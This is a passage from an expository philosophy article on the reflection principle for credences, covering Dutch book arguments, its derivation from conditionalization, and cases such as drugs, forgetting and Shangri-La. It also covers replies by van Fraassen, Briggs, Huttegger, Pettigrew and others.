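Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, later proposed a different test, modelled on logical consistency. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if they cannot all be true however we reinterpret their non-logical words. Similarly, on Mahtani's test, a set of bets reveals incoherence only if it loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. If we reinterpret "her credence in H is 1/3" to mean that her credence is some other number, van Fraassen's bettor no longer always loses. The bets for the laws of probability pass this test, but Mahtani leaves open whether those for conditionalization do. Rescorla agrees that the argument for reflection fails but rejects this explanation, because people bet on propositions. When two people bet on whether a horse will win, what the same words might have meant doesn't affect who pays.

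He begins his own explanation by dropping Lewis's assumption that evidence is always true. The bettor and the bookie still become certain of the same thing overnight, but it may be false. A sure loss must now be a loss in every case, including cases where both are wrong.

The bookie can still exploit the second bettor with a small change to his plan. In the morning, whatever the two of them believe about the weather, he offers her 2/3 of a dollar for the ticket against Table Hands, with the sale void if it did not rain. She accepts either way, because she thinks the price is fair if she is certain that it rained, and has no reason to object if she is certain that it was dry, since she then expects the sale to be void. The sale therefore goes through whenever it did rain, even if both of them believe that it didn't. She loses 1/30 of a dollar every time.

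The same plan fails against the first bettor if she conditionalizes. Suppose that in the morning she and the bookie both become certain of E, the proposition that her credence in H is 1/3. Conditionalizing on E changes her credence in H to P(H given E), which is 1/4. She is now wrong about her own credence, which she is certain is 1/3. But the ticket against Table Hands is worth 75 cents to her, so she turns down the bookie's offer of 67 cents. Rescorla proves more generally that nobody who obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes on whatever she becomes certain of is open to a sure loss of this kind, whether or not she satisfies reflection.

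This also explains why van Fraassen's strategy seemed to work. If whatever a bettor becomes certain of must be true, then she must have a credence of 1/3 in H after learning E, whereas conditionalizing would give her 1/4. The set-up therefore forces her to violate conditionalization, and the bookie profits from that.

Rescorla admits that a bettor who is certain of a falsehood about her own credence is strange, but his theorem also covers people who learn only ordinary facts about horses and weather. Van Fraassen replied in the same 2023 issue of the journal *Noûs*, defending some of the principles that Rescorla rejects.

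Rescorla's explanation does not cover a bettor who cannot be wrong about her own credences, because there are no cases in which she escapes the loss. Rescorla is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that a bookie could exploit such a bettor if she violated reflection, but this doesn't trouble him because no such people exist. Yet even a bettor who knew her own credences perfectly could misjudge horses. She could foresee that a persuasive tipster would leave her too hopeful about Table Hands by morning, and that she would know exactly how hopeful she had become. The bookie could then be sure of his 1/30 of a dollar, but she would still be right today to put the horse's chances at 1/4, supposing she becomes that hopeful.

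## When reflection follows from the laws of probability

If someone is certain that she will learn something true and conditionalize on it, reflection follows from the laws of probability alone. The proof is short and doesn't involve bets, but it rests on several assumptions that people often fail to meet.

Suppose a collector owns a painting that may be by a famous artist, and let A be the proposition that it is genuine. Tomorrow a laboratory will tell her whether its pigment matches the artist's other work. Tonight her credences are these:

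| | Genuine | Not genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment matches | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Pigment does not match | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

Her credence in A is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6 given a match, and 0.06/0.6 = 0.1 given no match. She is certain that she will learn the true result and conditionalize on it, so she knows that tomorrow's credence will be one of these two numbers. Her expected credence for tomorrow is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, which equals her credence now.

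The general proof works the same way. Let E₁, ..., Eₙ be the things she might learn. They form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Let qᵢ be P(A given Eᵢ).

1. Since exactly one of the E's is true, P(A) is the sum of all the P(A and Eᵢ).
2. By the definition of conditional credence, each P(A and Eᵢ) equals qᵢ × P(Eᵢ).
3. She is certain that her later credence in A will be qᵢ if Eᵢ is true, so the sum of the terms qᵢ × P(Eᵢ) is her expectation of that later credence.

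This is the expectation form. For the conditional form, let X be the proposition that p_later(A) = r, and suppose P(X) is above zero. She is certain that X is true exactly when she learns one of the E's for which qᵢ = r. There may be several of these. Adding up the terms for those E's alone gives

P(A and X) = the sum of r × P(Eᵢ) = r × P(X),

and dividing by P(X) gives P(A given X) = r.

### Credence as a martingale

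Suppose the laboratory will also X-ray the painting the following day. After a match, the X-ray will change her credence from 0.6 to either 0.9 or 0.3. After a mismatch, it will change her credence from 0.1 to either 0.2 or 0. In each case, the two outcomes are equally probable. Her credence tomorrow will therefore equal her expectation, at that point, of her credence the day after, whether or not there is a match.

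A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. A gambler's fortune over a series of fair bets is one example. The credences of anyone who is certain to go on conditionalizing on true members of known partitions are another, because the proof above applies again at every step.

The martingale property requires more than tonight's credence matching the average the collector expects later. Suppose she could foresee that her credence would fall on average from 0.6 to 0.5 after a match, and rise on average from 0.1 to 1/6 after a mismatch. Tonight she would still expect a credence of 0.3 in two days' time, since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.3. But these predictable changes would violate the martingale property, under which a rise today gives no reason to expect either a further rise or a fall tomorrow.

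The croissant example's limit on a single large change of credence also applies to a series of tests. The collector's chance of ever reaching 0.9 from 0.3 is at most 0.3/0.9, or one third, however many tests she orders, even if she decides when to stop as she goes along. With the two tests described, the chance is 0.4 × 0.5, or one fifth.

### Dropping the assumptions

Suppose the laboratory's letter is always correct but the collector may misread it. She thinks that if the pigment does not match, there is a 1/6 chance that she will read "match" and become certain that it does, whether or not the painting is genuine. She will conditionalize on whatever she reads. Her chance of ending up at 0.6 is now 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so her expected later credence is 0.35, although her present credence is still 0.3. Her credence in A tonight, given that she will end up at 0.6, is (0.24 + 0.01)/0.5 = 0.5.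 Both forms of reflection fail because she may become certain of something false.

Reflection can fail even when someone learns only truths, if the propositions she might learn can be true together. Suppose a ring is equally likely to be in any of three drawers, and a friend who knows where it is will truthfully tell her either "drawer 2 is empty" or "drawer 3 is empty". Both sentences are true if the ring is in drawer 1, so conditionalizing on whichever one she hears will raise her credence in drawer 1 from 1/3 to 1/2, and she can foresee this. She should instead conditionalize on the fact that her friend chose to say that sentence. If he tosses a coin whenever he has a choice, her credence stays at 1/3. The Monty Hall problem has the same structure.

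She must also be certain of her own updating rule. Suppose the collector will in fact conditionalize but thinks there is a 1/4 chance that news of a match will excite her into a credence of 0.8. Her expected later credence is 0.32, and her credence in A, given that her later credence will be 0.8, is only 0.6 rather than the 0.8 that reflection requires. A collector who is wrongly certain that she will conditionalize still satisfies reflection tonight, however badly she updates tomorrow.

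The derivation therefore concerns the credences she thinks she may have, which can differ from the ones she might actually reach. Weisberg (2007) showed in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge* that van Fraassen's 1995 argument from conditionalization to reflection conflates the two.

The derivation also requires the collector to know her present credences. Suppose she is certain that she will conditionalize but believes that her present credence in A given a match is 0.8, when it is really 0.6. She will then expect a later credence in A of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38.

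*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) gives an example in which a person's expected later credence differs from her present one because she will not know what her later credence is. Someone will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the person will learn this and become certain of it. If it lands tails, she will learn nothing and her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Her present credence in heads is 0.5, but her expected later credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If she could tell after the toss that she was still uncertain, she could work out that the coin had landed tails. But she won't be able to tell, because she will think it possible that she is already certain of heads.

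This is another case of overlapping lessons, since learning nothing is compatible with both heads and tails. The collector in the original example doesn't have this problem. Once she is certain of a match, and certain that a match puts her credence at 0.6, she is certain that her credence is 0.6, so knowledge of her later credences follows from the other assumptions. According to Briggs, Weisberg's derivation assumes that the agent is certain she will remain perfectly introspective, which is more than the proof requires.

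### Qualified and Distorted Reflection

Briggs builds these conditions into the principle. Assume that an agent knows her present conditional credences, that her possible lessons form a partition, and that she can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update. Qualified Reflection then requires the conditional form, provided that for every possible lesson B:

- she is certain that her later credence in A given B will equal her present credence in A given B;
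- P(B given p_later(B) = 1) = 1, so that she is certain B is true on the supposition that she will become certain of it.

The excitable collector fails the condition about conditional credences. The collector who may misread her letter fails the condition about truth, because her credence in a match given that she will become certain of one is only 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

Qualified Reflection gives no advice to anyone with even a slight doubt about her future updating. Briggs therefore adds a formula that corrects for the doubt, called Distorted Reflection:

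P(A given p_later(A) = r) = r − D_r.

Here D_r measures how much too high she expects a later credence of r to be. To calculate it, let W stand for a possible lesson together with the proposition that p_later(A) = r. Then

D_r = the sum, over every such W, of [r − P(A given W)] × P(W) / P(p_later(A) = r).

In Briggs's example, adapted from Maher, you are 90 per cent sure that a magician called Persi knows how a fair coin has landed, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says "heads", there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows, a 5 per cent chance that he has guessed correctly and a 5 per cent chance that he has guessed wrongly. So your present credence in heads, given that he says it, is 0.95. You will be certain of heads only if he says so, which has probability 0.5. Hence D₁ = (1 − 0.95) × 0.5/0.5 = 0.05, and your credence in heads now, supposing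 that you will be certain of heads, should be 0.95.

The answer is the same if Persi speaks quickly when he is guessing and you could notice this but won't. There is then a 0.45 chance of a slow "heads", which you should fully believe, and a 0.05 chance of a quick one, in which you should have a credence of only 0.5. So D₁ = (0 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05)/0.5, which is again 0.05, the same correction for a small chance of being very wrong as for a certainty of being slightly wrong.

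The correction can vary with r. Suppose a scientific hypothesis is hard to test. If you expect to have a credence of 0.45 in it, you may well think you will have reached that credence by sensible updating. If you expect to be certain of it, an error is more likely. So you could take a future credence of 0.45 at face value but discount future certainty.

Briggs acknowledges that Distorted Reflection is a consequence of the probability calculus. If we multiply out the sum, D_r equals r minus P(A given p_later(A) = r), so all coherent credences satisfy the formula, even those of someone who expects to go mad. The formula helps a person work out how far to trust a later credence, much as Bayes's theorem helps in calculating a conditional probability, but she can't use it to show that she trusts that credence too much.

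### Learning without a proposition

Sometimes a person changes her mind without learning anything she could put into a sentence. The collector might look at the painting for an hour and become more confident. Skyrms calls this black-box learning. The derivation doesn't cover it, because there is no list of things she might learn to sum over.

Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, argues from accuracy instead, using the squared penalty. In the manager example, the interview will leave her at 0.8 or 0.2 when she should be at 0.6 or 0.4. Tonight, her expected penalty given that she ends up at 0.8 is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. If she moved to 0.6 whenever she found herself at 0.8, it would be 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The figures for 0.2 and 0.4 are the same. Her present credence of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25, so she expects the interview to make her less accurate,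 even though it gives her useful information.

In general, if her credence in A given that p_later(A) = r is c, then keeping r rather than switching to c adds (r − c)² to her expected penalty. This addition is zero only when r = c, which is the conditional form of reflection. Huttegger proves the result for both finite and infinite sets of possibilities, and for a wide class of inaccuracy measures. The proof assumes that she can already express every proposition about what her later credence will be, but not that she conditionalizes on anything.

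The conclusion is only that nobody can violate reflection while thinking that she will form her later credences in an epistemically rational way. Ulysses, who has no such confidence in his later self, is right to violate it. Huttegger likewise treats Dutch strategies as a diagnosis. They reveal a conflict between present credences and expected later ones, but they don't determine which to change, or whether to change either. The accuracy argument has a gap, however. The manager can replace 0.8 with 0.6 only if she can tell that her credence is 0.8, so a person who won't know her later credences may be unable to make the improvement.

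In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) proves a converse of the derivation. A change from a present credence function to a set of possible later ones can be represented as conditioning if and only if a general form of reflection connects them. If the collector's credences after an hour of looking will be related to her present ones in this way, we can describe her as having conditioned on some proposition in a richer set of possibilities, even if she could never say what that proposition was.

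### When what one learns may be false

The collector who may misread her letter violates both forms of reflection, but she satisfies the Weak General Reflection Principle, which Pettigrew (2020) defends in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*. This principle requires a person's present credence function to be a weighted average of the credence functions she might have later, with the same weights for every proposition. This is stricter than requiring each present credence to lie within the range of possible later ones. Suppose someone will later have either credence 0 in both of two propositions or credence 1 in both. If her present credences in them are 0.3 and 0.6, each lies within its range, but no single set of weights produces both.

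The collector's present credences are all weighted averages of the credences she might have later, with weight 0.4 on the function she will have if she reads "match" and 0.6 on the other. These weights are her credences that the pigment does and does not match, but her credence that she will read "match" is 0.5. She therefore satisfies Pettigrew's principle while violating the expectation form.

The principle also implies conditionalization. Suppose she will become certain of exactly one of several mutually exclusive propositions, and write p_j for the credence function she will have if she becomes certain of E_j. Then p_j gives E_j credence 1 and her other possible future credence functions give it 0, so the weight on p_j must be P(E_j). The others also give "A and E_j" credence 0, so P(A and E_j) = P(E_j) × p_j(A). If P(E_j) is above zero, dividing by it gives p_j(A) = P(A given E_j). The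 argument holds even if the proposition she becomes certain of is false.

Pettigrew supports the principle with a betting theorem and an accuracy theorem. Anyone who violates the principle is open to a sure loss, even against a bookie who never learns which later credences she has. Suppose the collector's credence in A is 0.3 tonight and is certain to be at least 0.4 tomorrow. The bookie can buy a one-dollar ticket on A from her tonight for 31 cents and sell it back tomorrow for 39 cents, making 8 cents without learning her new credence. This avoids Rescorla's objection that van Fraassen's bookie must never misjudge the bettor's credence. By the accuracy theorem, a person violates the principle exactly when some other combination of present and later credences would be more accurate in total, whatever the truth is and whichever later credences she ends up with.

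If a drug will make someone confident that she can fly, her present and later credences are jointly irrational according to the principle. Pettigrew accepts this because he can still say that the later credences are the ones at fault. He is less sure about people who think that the same evidence can rationally support more than one credence. Such a person might know that she takes a more extreme view when tired in the evening and a milder one in the morning, with no new evidence in between. Each view is permissible by her standards, but together they violate the principle. Pettigrew has no firm intuition that she is irrational and leaves the reader to decide.

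### Violating reflection without a sure loss

Zollman and Dorst ask whether a person can violate reflection and still be safe from a bookie. They compare the coin-tosser who won't know her later credences with another who will. The second person is also certain tonight that she will learn of heads if it happens and that her credence in heads will stay at 0.5 if the coin lands tails. But if it does land tails, this person, whom Zollman and Dorst call unstable, will know that she is still uncertain and will suspect that the coin landed heads without her learning of it. She gives that possibility no credence tonight.

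Suppose each person must post the price at which she will buy or sell tickets. Tonight the bookie buys a one-dollar ticket on heads from her for 50 cents. If she posts a dollar tomorrow, he does nothing, and she owes him a dollar because the coin landed heads. If she posts 50 cents, he sells her two tickets on heads at that price, and both are worthless because the coin landed tails. She loses 50 cents either way. The person who lacks self-knowledge can escape this loss, unlike the unstable person, by noticing that she is about to post 50 cents and inferring that the coin landed tails, but then she no longer violates reflection. The same thing happens if the bookie proposes the bets and she reveals her credence by refusing one.

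Zollman and Dorst then consider a bookie who must decide tonight exactly which bets he will offer on each day. He can still guarantee a profit from the unstable person. Tonight he offers her a bet that wins 2 dollars on tails, loses 1 dollar if she learns of heads and loses 100 dollars if the coin lands heads without her learning of it. She accepts because she thinks the 100-dollar loss is impossible. Tomorrow's bet wins 7 dollars if the coin landed heads without her learning of it, loses 3 dollars on tails and otherwise pays nothing. If the coin lands tails, she accepts this bet too, because she then thinks tails and heads without her learning of it are equally likely. She loses at least a dollar whatever happens.

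No such fixed set of bets guarantees a loss for the person who lacks self-knowledge. Tomorrow she will either have the same credences as tonight or be certain of the truth, so she expects to do at least as well on any choice by leaving it until then. Credences are called modest when the person who has them is unsure what they are, as she is. She can violate reflection without facing a sure loss, provided that she doesn't learn her credences by acting on them.

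A violation that disappears at the first bet may not matter much. Zollman and Dorst argue that a violation can last longer only if the link between credence and action is unreliable. For instance, someone with a credence of 0.6 might bet as if it were 0.5 on one occasion and 0.7 on another, so she couldn't learn her credence from a single bet. But it is then unclear what should count as a sure loss, and Zollman and Dorst leave this question open, because even someone with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails would sometimes refuse one of the bets needed to exploit her.

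Trying to obey reflection could also make her worse off. She might raise her credence in heads tonight from 0.5 to 0.75, to match her expected later credence. If she would then stay at 0.75 when the coin lands tails, her expected later credence would become 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375, and she would have to keep raising her credence until she was certain that a fair coin would land heads. She could instead satisfy reflection by resolving to stay at 0.5 even if she learned that the coin had landed heads, but then she would be ignoring evidence.

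### Infinitely many possible observations

The derivation added up finitely many terms. If a later credence could take any value in a continuous range, each value may have probability zero, and the conditional form as stated then imposes no constraint. Huttegger therefore requires that, with probability 1, one's credence in A conditional on the later credence equals that later credence. He also assumes countable additivity, the rule that one's credence that some possibility on an infinite list of mutually exclusive ones is true equals the sum of one's credences in each. De Finetti accepted this rule only for finite lists. Without it for infinite lists, reflection can fail even for someone who updates perfectly.

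Suppose someone draws two tickets independently from a lottery with a ticket for every positive whole number, and you think every number equally likely. Each number must have credence 0, because the same positive credence in enough numbers would add up to more than 1. By symmetry, your credence that the second ticket has the larger number is at most 1/2. You look at the first ticket and see 1,000,000. Only a million numbers are no larger than that, and together they have credence 0, so you become certain that the second ticket has the larger number. You would have become certain of this whatever number you saw. If you had looked at the second ticket instead, you would have become certain that the first had the larger number.

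The same trouble can arise even when you give positive credence to everything you might observe. Suppose a fair coin selects one of two machines to print a number. Machine 1 prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Machine 2 prints any positive whole number, all equally likely. Every number has a positive credence, and all of it comes from machine 1. So whatever number appears, you will become certain that machine 1 printed it, although your credence in machine 1 is now only 1/2. This happens even though your evidence will be true, your possible lessons form a partition, and you know exactly how you will update. The derivation fails at its first step, because your credences in "machine 2 prints n" add up to 0 over all n, while your credence in machine 2 is 1/2.

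Reflection holds in a finite version in which machine 2 prints a number from 1 to 1,000. Seeing a 1 would raise your credence in machine 1 to about 0.998, a 10 would leave it at about 0.494, and a 20 would lower it to about 0.001. If machine 2 is printing, the number will usually be well above 20, so the drops in credence from large numbers balance the rises from small ones. In the infinite version, no number is large enough to lower your credence in machine 1.

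Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined such cases in "Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion" (1996). They showed that a person can't design an experiment that is certain to raise her credence in a hypothesis if her credences are countably additive, but may be able to if they aren't. They also pointed out that she might then pay to avoid seeing a free result. If you look at the printed number, you will be willing to pay 99 cents for a one-dollar ticket on machine 1, which is worth only 50 cents to you now. A bookie could buy that ticket from you tonight for 50 cents and sell it back tomorrow for 99, so conditionalizing doesn't protect you from a sure loss here.

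Goldstein (2001), in *Avoiding foregone conclusions*, analyses a paradox of this kind geometrically and proposes a resolution within finite additivity, including an account of the value of such data. The paradox conflicts with his earlier proposal that present preferences should follow known later ones, because you know now that tomorrow you will prefer a ticket on machine 1 to a ticket on machine 2, yet today you are indifferent between them. Countable additivity removes the conflict by ruling out a lottery in which every whole number is equally likely. Anyone who keeps both that lottery and a credence of 1/2 in each machine must give up either reflection or conditionalization on the number printed.

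## Foreseen irrationality and forgetting

The assumptions behind reflection can fail in ordinary cases as well as in infinite lotteries. People drink, forget things and stop thinking clearly, and they often know beforehand that they will.

In 1991 Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people sure they can fly. Suppose you ask a woman who is about to swallow a large dose how likely she is to be able to fly in an hour, given that she will then be 99 per cent confident that she can. The reflection principle implies that she should say 99 per cent. Christensen thinks, plausibly, that the sane answer is a very low number. She knows that she won't conditionalize, because the drug will raise her credence without giving her any evidence.

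The drinker in Maher's example, who expects to feel sure that he can drive home, breaks the same assumption in a more familiar way. He will have plenty of relevant evidence, including the empty glasses, but he will weigh it badly. Ulysses breaks it as well, because the sirens' song tells him nothing about the rocks and yet will change his mind about them. (He also expects to want different things, which is a separate problem.)

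Forgetting need not involve bad reasoning. In William Talbott's example, also from 1991, a woman eats spaghetti one evening in ten and is eating it tonight. In a year she will remember her habits but not this meal, so her credence that she had spaghetti on this date will be 0.1, which is right for someone who knows only her habits. But tonight she is certain that she is eating spaghetti, and supposing that her later credence will be 0.1 doesn't change this. The derivation of reflection doesn't apply here because it assumed that evidence accumulates. Conditionalizing can never lower a credence of 1, so anyone who expects to lose a certainty expects to revise their credences in some other way.

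### The road to Shangri-La

In 2003 Frank Arntzenius described a traveller who loses a certainty without forgetting anything. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide whether he will travel there through the mountains (heads) or by sea (tails). If he goes by sea, then as he enters the city the guardians will replace his memories of the voyage with false memories of the mountains. He knows all this. The coin lands heads, he walks through the mountains, and nobody tampers with his memory.

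On the mountain road, the traveller is certain that the coin landed heads. Inside the city he remembers the mountains, but he would also remember them if the coin had landed tails, so Arntzenius holds that his credence in heads should fall to 1/2. The traveller can foresee this while still on the road, so he violates reflection there. The violation arises because he won't be able to tell later which evidence he has had, even though he isn't drunk or forgetful. Before the toss, his credence in heads was 1/2 and he expected it to be 1/2 in the city, so reflection holds between those two times.

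The traveller really does remember the mountains, though he cannot check that his memory is genuine. One could object that a genuine memory still entitles him to stay certain, but a rule that applies only to people with genuine memories is little help to someone in his position. A traveller who had come by sea would also think that his memories were genuine, and would become certain of a falsehood.

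A bookie could take 50 cents from the traveller by selling him, in the mountains and for a dollar, a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads, and then buying it back for 50 cents in the city. If the traveller had gone by sea, the bookie would have done the same with a ticket on tails. But this works only because the bookie knows more than the traveller. To know which ticket to buy back, he must remember how the coin landed when the traveller cannot be sure of it.

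### Opinion as commitment

Van Fraassen defends reflection against such cases by appealing to a view he calls voluntarism. On this view, someone who says "rain seems 80 per cent likely to me" is taking a stand, much as she would by making a promise, rather than reporting a fact about her psychology. In "Belief and the Will" he argued that a person has to stand behind the opinions she will form later as well as those she has now.

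Van Fraassen illustrates the difference between predicting one's own behaviour and committing to it with a proposal of marriage. Suppose you ask someone to marry you, and she replies that she fully intends to and that, statistically, 78 per cent of such intentions lead to marriage. Even if you believe all of this, she has answered as an observer of her own behaviour when you wanted a commitment. For van Fraassen, someone who says that her own future judgments will probably be wrong makes the same mistake, because she is forecasting opinions that she is responsible for forming properly.

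Commitments cover only what a person can control. If she expects to be dead or in a coma at the later time, she expects to have no opinions then, so reflection requires nothing of her. In his death and disability defence, van Fraassen extends this to people who talk in their sleep, repeat what a torturer dictates or act on a hypnotist's suggestion. They may sound convinced, but in his view they are not expressing opinions of their own. The defence implies that the woman who takes LSQ won't have a credence of 0.99 that she can fly, only a condition that looks like one from outside.

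Where a person keeps some control, van Fraassen relies on what he calls the integrity defence. In one example, a scientist's team has established that belief in materialism, the view that everything is physical, is due to a dietary deficiency. The scientist is not a materialist, but he has learned that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. He seems to have scientific grounds for predicting that he will become a materialist for no good reason, and so for violating reflection. Van Fraassen thinks the scientist should instead reply that, having been warned, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons.

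This needn't be wishful thinking. Some people with chilblains can predict rain from the pain. If their condition gets worse, they learn to wait for a sharper pain before predicting rain, often without deliberate calculation. The scientist could likewise notice a growing sympathy for materialism and discount it, rather than mistake it for his considered opinion. If the deficiency destroyed even this ability, he would no longer have considered opinions on the subject, and the disability defence would apply.

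Anyone who offers a counterexample to reflection therefore faces a dilemma. Either the person in the example can manage her later opinions, in which case she should commit herself to managing them well, or she can't, in which case they aren't her opinions.

### Where the dilemma fails

A person can make a commitment sincerely and still plan for its failure. A borrower who promises to repay a loan may offer her house as security without casting doubt on her sincerity. The ropes that hold Ulysses to the mast are the same kind of security. The scientist could likewise resolve to judge materialism fairly and still ask a well-fed colleague to check his reasoning in five years. That would be more responsible than relying on the resolution alone, but it makes sense only if he has some credence that he will fail.

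Green and Hitchcock defended a mild form of reflection with their example of Rational Joe, but argued that voluntarism is not especially well suited to explain the principle. Someone who regards statements of credence as plain self-description can also make sense of it, since Joe satisfies reflection without having to promise anything.

Van Fraassen's voluntarism also holds that anyone who follows a rule for revising beliefs must follow a Bayesian one, but that a rational person need not follow any rule. Kvanvig (1994), in *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology*, argues that the case against non-Bayesian rules is unsound and that voluntarism faces a fatal dilemma. The dilemma arises because ordinary reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that further information can defeat a conclusion that was well supported.

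The death and disability defence is most plausible for sleep-talkers and least plausible for someone who has shared a bottle of wine over dinner. She can argue, make plans and bet on her ability to drive, and if she causes an accident, other people will hold her responsible for misjudging that ability, so it would be strange to say that she has no opinion about whether she can drive. Van Fraassen admits that the cases form a continuum, but he calls Maher's drinker unrealistic because nobody is certain what drink will do to him, and it might make him gloomy and underconfident.

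The objection doesn't need that certainty, however. Suppose a woman is going to a party, and let A be the proposition that she will be able to drive home safely at midnight. On the supposition that her credence in A will then be 0.9, she thinks it three times as likely that she will have stayed sober as that she will have been drinking. If she is sober, 0.9 will be about right. If she has been drinking, the right figure will be 0.3. Her credence in A now, given a later credence of 0.9, should be

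3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.75.

In 1988 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed to restrict reflection to changes of opinion that the person herself regards as reasonable. We can write his version as

P(A given p_later(A) = r, and the change is reasonable) = r.

This applies to the woman if she stays sober, and it leaves open what she should think if she doesn't. Briggs's Qualified Reflection is a more exact restriction of the same sort. Jeffrey's version would be empty if "reasonable" meant only "such that I would adopt the result". But we can usually tell whether a change is reasonable from how it comes about, for example through a road test or through drinking, before we ask whether to adopt the credence it produces.

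Van Fraassen could keep the principle unchanged by saying that if she drinks, she will have no credence in A at midnight, only an inclination to drive. Supposing that her later credence is 0.9 then means supposing that she stays sober, so she can trust that credence. But before the party she must decide whether to leave her car keys with the host, and for this she has to consider what she will do if she drinks, whether or not we call her state of mind an opinion. Jeffrey's restriction and the disability defence lead her to the same decision, but Jeffrey's restriction doesn't require her to deny that drunk people have beliefs.

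Van Fraassen replies differently to the case of forgetting. He changes the meal from spaghetti to a breakfast croissant, and suggests that a year later he should have a definite opinion about how often he used to eat croissants but no opinion about any particular day. His later opinion about that day would then be completely vague, and General Reflection would allow any present credence, including certainty. But someone who knows that she ate spaghetti one evening in ten, and knows nothing special about the date in question, has a good reason for a credence of 0.1. She would be foolish to bet at even odds that she ate it that evening.

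He also objects that a person who regards her later opinions as irrelevant to the truth seems to have no reason to form them. But the diner's later credence can be useful to her in a year, when she will have nothing better to go on, even if it is no use to her tonight.

Van Fraassen doesn't claim that people must always obey reflection. He thinks that irrationality is normal and often permissible, and that people can violate the principle more or less badly, just as they can violate a moral rule. He suggests that he and his critics may disagree only about what to call rational.

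### A later self and a stranger

The forecaster in the training-manual example had good reason to expect his morning forecast to be better than his evening one. But a stranger's forecast might be better too, and it isn't obvious that one's own later opinion deserves extra trust.

Suppose the collector from the earlier example cannot read the laboratory's letter. Her credence that her painting is genuine would be 0.6 if she learned that the pigment matches and 0.1 if she learned that it doesn't. A stranger who has all her present evidence will read the letter and tell her only his credence, which will be 0.8 after a match and 0.05 after a mismatch. If he says 0.8, she should infer that the pigment matches and move to 0.6, rather than adopt his credence as she would have adopted her own later one.

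She trusts him less than herself because he weighs the evidence in a way she thinks is wrong, not because he is someone else. If he shared her conditional credences, she could trust him as much as herself. If she expected news of a match to excite her and he stayed calm, she should trust him more than herself. His agreement may also be better evidence than her own, because when she rechecks a sum she may repeat a slip that a stranger is less likely to make.

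Christensen defended a general principle of this kind, epistemic impartiality, in "Diachronic Coherence versus Epistemic Impartiality" (2000). He argued that, from a purely epistemic point of view, the fact that a belief is one's own at another time doesn't give it more authority than other people's beliefs. He was objecting to the idea that we should preserve as many old beliefs as possible when we learn something new. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) similarly groups our past and future selves with our friends and other advisors, between the experts we should defer to entirely and the fools we should ignore.

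Brian Hedden, in "Time-Slice Rationality", and Sarah Moss, in "Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy", went further in 2015. On the time-slice view, what a person should believe at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time, including what she then seems to remember. The view has no basic rules about how her beliefs at different times should fit together. This explains the verdict about Shangri-La. Once inside, a traveller who came through the mountains and one who came by sea would be in the same state of mind, so they should have the same credence in heads.

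Hedden also appeals to puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a man and builds two perfect copies of him. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original. If rationality required people's beliefs to fit their own earlier beliefs, each copy would have to settle this question before deciding what to believe about the weather. On the time-slice view, he can just consider his present evidence. Reflection remains useful as advice to defer to anyone, including a later self, who will have more evidence and reason well from it.

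A critic could reply with the example of a juror who switches every hour between guilty and not guilty, although he hears no new evidence. If both verdicts are reasonable, he is not unreasonable at any moment, yet something has surely gone wrong. Hedden answers that a body of evidence supports only one set of credences, so the juror must be unreasonable at least some of the time. People who think the same evidence can support different credences, the position that also troubled Pettigrew, cannot give this answer.

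A defender of reflection can also point out that the collector can resolve tonight to read the letter calmly, but can't make that resolution for the stranger. On the time-slice view, her resolution matters only as evidence that she will be calm. For van Fraassen, she hasn't made the resolution at all if she treats it as mere evidence. This gives her a reason to take more care over her own later opinion than over the stranger's, but if she knows that she usually fails to stay calm, it doesn't give her a reason to expect her own opinion to be more accurate.

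### Looking back from a worse position

Someone who has already forgotten something, or already drunk too much, has a better-informed self in the past. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, follows an idea of Michael Titelbaum's and turns reflection around for such people. If P is the earlier credence function and the change since then was for the worse, the later self should satisfy

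p_later(A given that the earlier credence function was P) = P(A).

A year after her dinner, the diner finds a note in which she wrote that she was certain she was eating spaghetti. If she trusts the note, her credence should go back from 0.1 to 1. Without the note, she should be 10 per cent confident that she was then certain of spaghetti and 90 per cent confident that she was certain of something else. Her expectation of her earlier credence in spaghetti is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which equals her present credence. The traveller in Shangri-La also expects his credence in heads while he was on the road to have equalled his present one, since 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

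People can also violate this requirement. In Spohn's example, someone has forgotten when he is due at the dentist. He can't coherently say that he guesses the appointment is on Wednesday but thinks he was quite sure yesterday that it was on Tuesday. Spohn suggests that the backward-looking principle also underlies our efforts to fight forgetting, such as keeping archives and inventing writing.

The principle has to exclude propositions about one's present credences. The forgetful diner may defer to her earlier self about dinner, but she knows what she thinks now better than that self did. Spohn shows that without this exception, her earlier self would have had to foresee with certainty exactly what her later credences would be.

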